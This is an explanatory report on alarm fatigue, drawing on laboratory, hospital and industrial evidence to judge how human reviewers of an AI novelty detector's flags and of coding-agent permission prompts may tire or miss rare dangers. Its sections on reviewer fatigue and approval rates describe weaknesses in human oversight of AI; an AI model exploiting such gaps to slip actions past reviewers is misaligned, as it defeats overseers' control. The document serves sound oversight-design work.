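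*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how 32 students responded to alarms of differing reliability. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On 40 of the 80 trials there was a failure, meaning the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to press a key. Some students had no alarm to help them. Others had a perfect alarm, one that gave 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, or one that missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The two imperfect alarms were wrong equally often.

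| Help with the gauge | Time to respond to a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Alarm with misses | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |
| Alarm with false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguished real failures from normal readings, with a score of zero meaning they did no better than chance. The students with the false-alarm-prone system took more than twice as long to respond as those with no alarm and were less accurate. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so the delay suggests they were checking the gauge before responding.

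The false alarms also reduced reliance. These students' alarm never missed, so they could safely ignore the gauge while the alarm was silent. But they tracked the target worse during silence than students with the perfect alarm did, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. Because this checking was unnecessary, it is better evidence of distrust than a low response rate is. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people stop trusting the system altogether, without distinguishing between types of error. The misses, by contrast, had no measurable effect on compliance.

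The groups had only about eight students each, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. Manzey and colleagues saw no clear effect of false alarms on reliance, though they hadn't designed their experiments to find one. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested an alerting system that gave four false alarms for every miss, and it improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. They concluded that designers can justify a higher false-alarm rate because systems prone to misses appear to be harmful.

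People who review a novelty detector's flags will see false alarms all day and almost never hear about a miss. In the example service, only about one in two million unflagged conversations is dangerous, and nobody reads it. If Meyer is right, these reviewers will neglect the flags but still assume that unflagged conversations are safe. If Dixon and colleagues are right, they will doubt the unflagged conversations too, but can do little about it because there are 9.8 million of them a day.

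Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of 20 earlier studies in 2007 and found that people did worse with an automated aid than without one when its reliability fell below about 70%. This well-known rule of thumb comes from tasks in which the events of interest were fairly common, and it is no use for judging a detector of rare dangers. The example detector gives the right answer for 98% of conversations, but that figure includes every conversation the detector correctly leaves unflagged, and a detector that never flagged anything would score over 99.999%.

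### False alarms that people can understand

Some false alarms do less damage than others, and may even help. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) used "false alarm" only for alarms that seem random to the driver. They called an alarm "unnecessary" if the driver doesn't need it but can see what set it off, such as a parking car that edges into the lane.

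Sixty-four people each drove in a simulator for about 27 minutes and met 12 harmless incidents and five dangerous ones. One group had a warning system that sounded only for the five dangers, and another had no warnings. The third group's system sounded for the dangers and the 12 harmless incidents, while the fourth group's sounded for the dangers and at 12 seemingly random moments. In each of the last two groups, 5 of the 17 warnings were for real dangers, a precision of 29%.

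Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the random ones. That comparison is a little unfair, because at an unnecessary alarm there was something on the road to brake for. Four of the dangerous incidents, in which both systems gave correct warnings, offer a better comparison. In those, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including the one whose warnings had all been correct. Those who had received random alarms braked less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warnings. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 for the system with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the random one.

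Precision alone can't explain these results, because it was identical in the two groups. Learned distrust explains them better. Lees and Lee argue that people learn how the system works from unnecessary alarms but learn nothing from random ones. They acknowledge that their study had few participants and no real danger, and that the drive was too short to show whether unnecessary alarms become annoying. In the fifth dangerous incident, which developed very quickly, the type of warning system made no detectable difference.

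A flag on harmless novelty resembles an unnecessary alarm more than a random one, because the detector is designed to respond to new things and has found one. But the reviewer can recognize this only if they can see what is new. Someone who opens a flagged conversation and finds Swahili will understand the flag at once. If the flag comes from an unusual pattern of activations in an ordinary-looking request for a recipe, the reviewer sees a high number with no explanation. Lees and Lee use a separate term, "unappreciated", for alarms that the designer intended but the user neither understands nor needs. They expected these alarms to reduce trust and compliance but didn't test them.

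How the operator describes the detector to reviewers may also affect how they respond to its flags. Reviewers who believe it finds danger would see the flag on the Swahili conversation as a mistake, while those who know it finds novelty would see the flag as correct but unimportant. Lees and Lee thought that a system's stated purpose could change how people take its alarms in this way, but left the question for later research.

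Even in the best case, their result is weak grounds for optimism about harmless novelty, because their drivers received only 12 unnecessary alarms alongside five useful ones. The example detector produces five flags a day on real danger, mixed in with 100,000 on harmless novelty and 98,000 on familiar conversations, which may well look random.

### Rare targets

People who respond to an alarm may still miss the target when they look for it, and experiments on visual search measure how often they do. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool and 30% when one in 100 did, because people who rarely find anything give up sooner.

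Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses might be slips of the hand. After dozens of pictures without a target, people get into a rhythm of pressing the "absent" key and press it again before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, the extra misses largely disappeared. Wolfe's group replied with harder searches that resembled X-ray luggage screening, and the extra misses persisted even when people could correct their answers. In those searches, rarity mainly made people demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms.

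An "undo" button in a review tool would help with slips, but not with errors that come from expecting a suspicious conversation to have an innocent explanation. That expectation is reasonable for a reviewer who has already seen 39,599 innocent explanations.

For a reviewer who sees only flagged conversations, the frequency of the target is the detector's precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous. A better detector therefore makes reviewers more likely to recognise dangerous conversations, as well as finding more of them. It is uncertain how far the picture experiments apply to reading, because people judged each picture within seconds, while a reviewer who spends three minutes on a conversation has more chances to notice something wrong.

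### Approving the actions of AI agents

The largest group of people reviewing AI systems today is probably the users of coding agents, which ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93% of these prompts. This doesn't establish that people click without reading, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% if 93% of the proposed actions were fine. Evidence of fatigue would have to come from the approval rate for actions that users should have refused, or from a rise in that rate as prompts accumulate.

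Other figures that Anthropic published in 2026 suggest that people change how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. The figures don't measure how many dangerous actions users caught.

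Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue could do to such a system. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows those below a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability r, the chance of recognising a dangerous action, depends on the number of actions ℓ already reviewed:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before fatigue sets in. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything through the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

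Danger can get through in two ways. With a high threshold, the guard allows dangerous actions that no person sees. With a low one, harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. As the guard escalates more actions, the share of danger that gets through therefore falls at first and then rises. Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions of a coding agent, chosen to be hard to judge:

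| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue curve was assumed, not measured. The formula makes simulated reviewers get worse as volume rises, so the simulation can't be evidence that real people do. It shows that if people tire in roughly this way, escalating more actions can make a system less safe. Turan knows of no study that has fitted such a curve to people reviewing the actions of AI agents, and calls for one.

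The formula also treats alarm fatigue as overload, since reliability depends only on the number of reviews. In the model, a reviewer whose last 60 escalations were all dangerous is as tired as one whose last 60 were all harmless, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on precision. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so two thirds counted as dangerous. A novelty detector's reviewers would face a far lower share of dangerous actions, and the model has no term for how that would affect them.

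The upturn in danger also depends on the order of review. Under this formula, an action at the back of the queue doesn't affect the review of earlier ones, and even an exhausted reviewer has a 20% chance of catching it. If people read the highest-scoring actions first, adding lower-scoring ones at the end could only reduce the danger that gets through. A team can choose this order when it works through a day's logged flags, but not when an agent is waiting for permission, because the agent needs its answers in the order it asks.

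Turan's other experiment suggests another reason to interpret approval rates carefully. Three language models, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. If people differ as much as these models did, some approvals that look careless will reflect sincere disagreement about risk.

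### From one in ten to one in 39,600

Every experiment described here used targets far more common than those a novelty detector is meant to find. The lowest alarm precision was 10%, in Manzey and colleagues' study, where each block of about 13 minutes contained roughly 42 alarms, four of them true. The example detector's precision is almost 4,000 times lower than that.

The search experiments tested targets no rarer than one in 100, so estimates for rarer targets are guesswork. Misses rose by 14 percentage points when the prevalence of targets fell from 10% to 1%. If they kept rising by 14 points for each further tenfold drop, reviewers would miss about 66% of the dangerous conversations at 1 in 39,600. If the effect levelled off below 1%, reviewers would miss about 30%, and if they stopped reading altogether, they would miss everything. The break-even point for the example service lies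 within this range, so its operator can't tell from the experiments whether review is worth paying for.

Some evidence suggests that detection keeps declining as targets become rarer. In 2014, Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Detection fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of an item's frequency, and players did extremely badly on the rarest items. These players were still finding other forbidden items regularly, whereas a reviewer of novelty flags may go months without finding anything.

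Participants in the laboratory were also told the right answer, which reviewers of unforeseen failures usually are not. A buzzer marked each mistake during Manzey and colleagues' practice block, and the screen flashed green or red after each of Dixon and colleagues' trials. A reviewer who dismisses a dangerous conversation may never learn of the mistake, and so may have no reason to become more careful. But most of the participants were students with only a few points or dollars at stake. Professionals have training and more serious reasons to pay attention, so records from hospital wards and air traffic control are a useful check on the laboratory results.

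A direct test would need about 100 dangerous conversations to estimate a miss rate of around 30% to within about nine percentage points. At the real frequency of one in 39,600 flags, participants would have to judge nearly four million flags, which would take one reviewer about 28,300 days of work. Planting extra dangerous conversations would shorten the test, but it would also make them more common, and researchers need to study how people respond when such conversations are rare.

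## Ignored alarms in hospitals

Hospital alarms are correct far less often than those in the laboratory experiments, and the professionals who answer them have patients who may die if they miss a real one. A bedside monitor tracks heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit, when its software detects a dangerous heart rhythm, or when a sensor stops working.

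### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

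Four nurses with doctorates checked 12,671 of these alarms for accuracy, covering six types of heart-rhythm alarm that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud. They compared each alarm with up to seven electrical traces of the heartbeat and with blood pressure and oxygen readings where available. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false, meaning that the patient did not have the rhythm the monitor reported. This often-quoted figure is based on only 3% of the audible alarms and 0.5% of all alarms.

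One patient accounted for 5,725 of the judged alarms. This patient's heartbeats looked small on six of the seven traces, so the software kept missing them and reporting that the heart had slowed or paused. Leaving this patient out would not change the share of false alarms much. Even if all 5,725 alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from the other patients were false too.

Patients' normal movements set off many of the alarms. Toothbrushing can shake the electrodes enough to produce what looks like a lethal rhythm on six traces while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. The bedside screens displayed only two traces, so a nurse could easily have seen the false rhythm without seeing the normal heartbeat.

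Other alarms were correct but useless. One patient had a lasting irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Few alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, may remain after excluding false alarms and accurate ones that don't call for treatment. Of 3,861 such alarms, 502 were accurate, and 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of the remaining 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 320 marked an emergency of this kind.

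The study by Drew and colleagues is good evidence of the alarm load on nurses, but it can't show whether that load made anyone slower or less careful, because it didn't measure how nurses responded.

### Why published false-alarm rates disagree

Published estimates of the share of alarms that are false vary widely. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites 72%, and *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites 85–99%. But Ceylan, Baran and Güneş (2021), in *Frequency of clinical alarms in intensive care units and nurses' sensitivity*, classed 70.8% of the alarms they observed in a Turkish hospital as valid, only 15.3% as false, and the rest as technical.

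Much of the disagreement comes from how "false" is defined. The 85–99% range covers alarms that were "false or clinically insignificant", so it includes correct readings that needed no treatment. Ceylan and colleagues had no separate category for these readings.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed patients at a children's hospital and judged whether each alarm was based on a correct reading and whether it needed action. They counted an alarm as needing action if it led to, or should have led to, treatment or a bedside consultation.

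| Unit | Alarms | Correct reading | Needed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care | 1,014 | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| General children's ward | 1,431 | 38.9% | 1.0% |

In intensive care, 24% of alarms were false if "false" means incorrect, and 87% were false if it also covers correct alarms that needed no action. On the ward, the figures were 61% and 99%. The difference was largest for the ward's heart-rate alarms. Of 266 alarms, 87% were correct, but none needed action.

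A hospital alarm triggered by a correct reading that needs no action is like a novelty detector's flag on a harmless new input, and an alarm triggered by a wrong reading is like a flag on a familiar input. Better sensors can remove only the alarms caused by wrong readings. If the monitors in the table had produced no wrong readings, the share of alarms that needed action would have risen from 12.9% to 17% in intensive care, and from 1.0% to 2.6% on the ward.

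Older false alarm rates also depend on which alarms are classed as false. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, describe a week in a children's intensive care unit in which 68% of 2,176 alarms were false. Staff handling the patients set off another 26%, and only 5% led to a change in treatment. A review could report the false alarm rate as 68%, or as nearly 95% if it included the alarms set off by staff.

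The definition doesn't explain everything. Ceylan and colleagues recorded only 144 alarms in 80 hours, of which about 22 were false, so their percentages are imprecise. Their units were also quiet, with about 43 alarms per bed per day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 70.8% and 15.3% without this context, attaches them to a rate of 950–987 alarms per patient per day, and credits another paper.

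### Whether needless alarms slow nurses down

Bonafide and colleagues also used their films to test for alarm fatigue. They recorded 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window. They compared this time with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action.

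| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The study's statistical model estimated that response time in intensive care rose from 2.8 minutes in the lowest group to 8.5 minutes in the highest, and on the ward from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. But the median response time on the ward was shortest in the highest group. The difference there was in the slowest responses, as a quarter of that group's alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

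These results fit alarm fatigue, but the study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were. A nurse may respond slowly because another patient needs help, or because this patient's sensor has been slipping all morning. Slow responses could also cause high counts of needless alarms, because these alarms accumulate while a nurse is away.

The group then ran a larger study with 38 nurses and 100 patients, and this time adjusted for several of these factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which only 50, or one in 235, needed action. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. It did not vary with the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours, so this study did not confirm the main finding of the first.

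Nurses' response times varied with the type of alarm, the number of patients they had, and the patient's alarm history. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal rhythms. They took 3.5 minutes if they had only one patient and 10.6 minutes if they had more than two. They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 minutes otherwise. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the average response to alarms that needed action was under one minute.

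The nurses were evidently good at guessing which alarms mattered. Bonafide and colleagues think they used rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm was to be life-threatening. If so, the median response time of ten minutes mostly reflects sensible priorities, which fits the explanation that people respond reasonably to low precision. The result for urgent alarms is encouraging, but it rests on at most 50 such alarms in a single unit.

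Alarm fatigue could still be part of the explanation. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, and more experienced ones in 8.8. Responses became slightly slower with each hour of a shift. Perhaps fatigue builds up over a whole shift or a career, and two hours is too short to detect it. Experienced nurses may instead have learned which alarms can wait. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how strongly alarm load and alarm fatigue are related, and don't agree on how to measure the fatigue.

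People who review a novelty detector's flags may not be able to prioritize them as well as these nurses prioritized alarms, because the nurses knew the alarm type, the patient's diagnosis and what had happened an hour before.

### Drug warnings and reminders

Hospitals and clinics also use software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the software gave them about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as overdue vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

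The researchers tested whether clinicians ignore alerts because they are overloaded or because they become desensitized, responding well to a new alert and then gradually stopping. The results favoured overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, someone who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% when there are four. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patient visits a clinician handled had no clear effect, so the problem was the number and quality of the alerts, not the amount of other work.

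Clinicians' acceptance of six reminders introduced during the study did not decline over time. This is fairly weak evidence against desensitization, since it covers only six reminders and 46 clinicians. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Low acceptance may be a cause of repeated reminders as well as a result of them, because clinicians who dismiss a reminder are likely to see it again at the patient's next visit. The study compared clinicians with one another without changing how many alerts anyone received, so it can't determine how much of the effect is due to fatigue.

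Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. Repeating these warnings had an effect of similar size, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment, partly because acceptance could hardly fall further. Similarly, when reviewers already dismiss nearly every alert, their dismissal rate can no longer show whether they are getting worse.

Ancker and colleagues note that doctors often have good reasons to override alerts, although some overrides have contributed to serious harm, including deaths. Staff can also habitually dismiss alerts without having alarm fatigue. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because staff didn't rely on the alerts in the first place.

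More recent evidence has not resolved the question of cause. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. According to the review, the study is limited because it relied partly on nurses' self-reports and observed them at only one point in time.

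### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, which makes medical-records software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

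At the study's threshold, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, but only about 12% of those stays involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%.

Even the correct alerts often added little, because doctors had already begun treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. An operator of a novelty detector could similarly calculate the number of alerts for each danger that the detector caught and other safeguards missed.

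Epic replied that hospitals could choose a different threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's advice that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But raising the threshold cannot reduce the number of misses, which was already high.

Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counted as a case of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A developer and an independent tester can therefore report very different recall for the same model even if both calculate it correctly.

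The results are for an old version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a revised version that defines the start of sepsis differently, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Another Michigan team reported in 2024 that the original model did much worse when they counted only predictions made before treatment began. Some of its apparent accuracy probably came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered.

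The 2021 Michigan study measured the model's errors but did not test how doctors responded to its alerts. It shows only that the conditions for alert fatigue were present, though it is often cited in discussions of the problem.

### Deaths attributed to ignored alarms

Most published death counts come from two American sources. One is a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reported problems with medical devices. It contains 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010, or about 100 a year. Some later accounts misreport this total as nearly 600 deaths in a single year.

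The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said in 2013 that it had received reports of 98 serious alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of which ended in death. It called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor.

These numbers don't measure how many people died from alarm fatigue, because "alarm-related" covers much more than alarms that staff heard and ignored. In 36 of the Joint Commission's 98 cases, someone had inappropriately turned off an alarm, and in 25 the alarm was not audible everywhere it needed to be, though a hospital can report several factors for one event. Fatigue may have led people to turn some alarms off, but it doesn't explain alarms that were inaudible because of a faulty speaker.

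The count also depends on which cases are included. When *The Boston Globe* had experts examine the FDA's database for the same period, they looked only at deaths involving problems with patient monitors and found 216, less than half the other count.

Both sources depend on hospitals and manufacturers to report events, so they probably miss many deaths. They also include patients who might have died even with a prompt response. Neither compares hospitals that have many needless alarms with hospitals that have few, which would be necessary to estimate the effect of the alarms.

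A well-known death in 2010 shows how hard it is to establish the cause even in a single case. Drew and colleagues report that the patient's monitor gave several low heart rate warnings before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. But according to *The Boston Globe*, staff had accidentally left the monitor's crisis alarm off. The nurses may have stopped noticing the warnings, but the crisis alarm might still have brought them to the bedside if it had been on.

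*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) accurately reports that the FDA and the Joint Commission attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. The incidents are good evidence that missed alarms can precede deaths, but poor evidence of how often fatigue is the reason.

### Programmes to reduce alarms

Hospitals can remove a large share of their alarms. Fernandes and colleagues cite reviews in which briefly delaying alarms cut false alarms by 25% to 67%, and various programmes cut the total number of alarms by 18.5% to 89%.

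Delays work because many readings return to normal by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a newborn unit in Kenya lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have removed nearly all of those, but it would also have delayed every other alarm by 30 seconds.

How long a monitor should wait before sounding an alarm depends on how dangerous the condition is. Drew and colleagues calculated that a ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the 168 accurate ventricular tachycardia alarms while keeping the alarms for all 12 emergencies. They rejected a 30-second delay because the patients in those 12 cases would have been in cardiac arrest for 30 seconds before the alarm sounded.

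The 89% reduction came from a heart unit at Boston Medical Center. Staff widened the heart-rate limits and silenced many minor alarms, but upgraded others to crisis alarms that a nurse had to answer. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 a week to 9,967. The hospital reported no harm from missed events and half as many emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest. These results are promising, but the project compared one unit before and after the change, and arrests are rare enough on a single unit that their number could halve by chance.

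Reducing the number of alarms doesn't always relieve nurses' alarm fatigue. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* found that new default settings and staff training in a transplant and cardiac unit reduced alarms by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, but concluded that this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Only 24 of the 39 nurses who answered the first survey also answered the second, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

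Training may improve responses to alarms without removing the alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, still less than half, after intensive care nurses received a manual. The researchers counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and either dealt with the cause or told a doctor.

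Evidence that fewer alarms save lives is much harder to obtain. In the San Francisco units, 3.7% of patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest. If a programme prevented a quarter of these arrests, a trial would need about 11,500 patients, roughly two years of admissions to all five units, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it assigned whole units to the programme, because patients in the same unit share nurses. A small project's report of no harm is therefore weak evidence that its changes were safe.

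Hospitals also struggle to tailor alarms to each patient, because the monitors are hard to use. Sowan and colleagues asked 30 intensive care nurses to perform 40 common tasks on a monitor of the type used in their units. Only two of the tasks were completed by all 30 nurses. Half failed to change the lower limit for blood pressure, and 14 could not turn off the alarms for an irregular heartbeat. Turning off those alarms is one of the changes that would have helped the San Francisco patient whose monitor raised 211 alarms an hour.

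## Ignored and disabled alarms in plants, transport and security centres

Reports of hospital deaths rarely establish what happened to a particular alarm, but official investigations of industrial and transport accidents go into far more detail. They describe three kinds of failure: too many alarms sounded at once at a Welsh refinery, alarms had become routine on the Washington Metro, and the authorities had switched off most of a warning system at Guam's airport. Investigators study only the cases that ended badly, so their reports can't show how often people coped with similar alarm loads.

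### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, and an explosion followed about five hours later. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, summarises its investigation in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The control system showed a vessel's outlet valve as open when it had closed. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel and could leave only through the pressure relief system, which could not cope. A pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

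HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, and two operators were supposed to recognise, acknowledge and act on all of them. Priority labels were little help. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many only gave information. The operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

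The operators' best option was probably to shut the unit down earlier, which they could have done without understanding each alarm. HSE listed the attempts to keep it running among the failures, along with control displays that gave no overview of the process. It also recommended that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. A company that runs AI agents could follow the same advice by having software pause an agent when flags arrive faster than people can read them.

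### Where the limits on alarms come from

HSE commissioned a wider study, which found that the alarm problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) traces much of EEMUA 191, the best-known guide to industrial alarms, to that study. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) first published the guide in 1999 and published the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024. The International Society of Automation's standard, ISA-18.2, has limits similar to the guide's, with an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes and at most ten in any ten minutes.

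HPOG's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), written for the oil and gas industry, lists the EEMUA limits of the time:

| Period | Alarms for one operator | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
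| 10 minutes after an upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| 10 minutes after an upset | 20–100 | Hard to cope with |
| 10 minutes after an upset | Over 100 | Operator likely to abandon the alarm system |

At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms per ten minutes.

IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains the limit of one alarm every ten minutes in normal running by how long an alarm takes to handle. An operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond. EEMUA 191 also advises that operators spend no more than a third of their time on alarms. These two rules don't fit together well, because alarms arriving at the limit would fill the whole shift. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article hosted by the control-system maker Emerson, acknowledges that the targets rest largely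 on the practical experience of companies represented on the committees that set them.

Experiments suggest that operators can handle more alarms than the limits allow. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two studies at Louisiana State University. In the first, students in a pipeline simulator responded as quickly to ten alarms in ten minutes as to one, but more slowly to 20. In the second, professional refinery and pipeline operators worked for an hour at each of several higher rates. They spent about 19 seconds on each alarm at 15 per ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30. A queue began to form at 30, because someone who needs 26 seconds for each alarm can clear only 23 in ten minutes. The operators kept up with the more important alarms by spending less time on the rest.

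The researchers call the published limits conservative, but the people they tested had only alarms to handle. Even at 19 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken the two operators almost 44 minutes. Ordinary plants also often exceed the limit for normal running. In a study of 37 control consoles, the median was 1.77 alarms per ten minutes.

EEMUA 191 also includes a questionnaire on which operators rate each alarm from "action" to "nuisance". Atkinson tested it by having qualified operators rate identical alarms in two simulator exercises. Agreement was 0.18 among the 13 operators in one exercise and 0.20 among the six in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability and 0 is none. One alarm received all five possible ratings. The HSE study had called the questionnaire's scoring weights "fairly arbitrary", but the guide did not repeat that warning. Reviewers of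 AI flags may disagree as much about what counts as dangerous, so a team should have several people label the same flags before it trusts a precision figure based on those labels.

### Applying the limits to AI flags

One alarm every ten minutes is 48 in an eight-hour shift. Each reviewer in the example service reads 140 flags a day, nearly three times as many. If each read only 48, the service would need about 4,125 reviewers instead of 1,415 to cover its 198,005 daily flags.

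The limit is strict because a plant operator also has a plant to run. At three and a half minutes each, 48 flags take about a third of a shift, the same share of time that EEMUA 191 allows for alarms. The limit is therefore a fair starting point for an engineer who judges flags on top of another job. A full-time reviewer can probably read more, but the plant standards offer no guidance on how many more they can read before becoming less careful.

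The limit for busy periods, by contrast, allows far more alarms than a reviewer could handle. The professionals in the simulator took three to four minutes to deal with ten alarms, and a reviewer needs about as long for a single flagged conversation. Three flags in ten minutes would take up all of a reviewer's time, and a fourth would have to wait. A logged conversation can wait without harm, but an agent that has stopped to ask permission sits idle, and one that carries on may complete a dangerous action before anyone looks. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures to their own situation.

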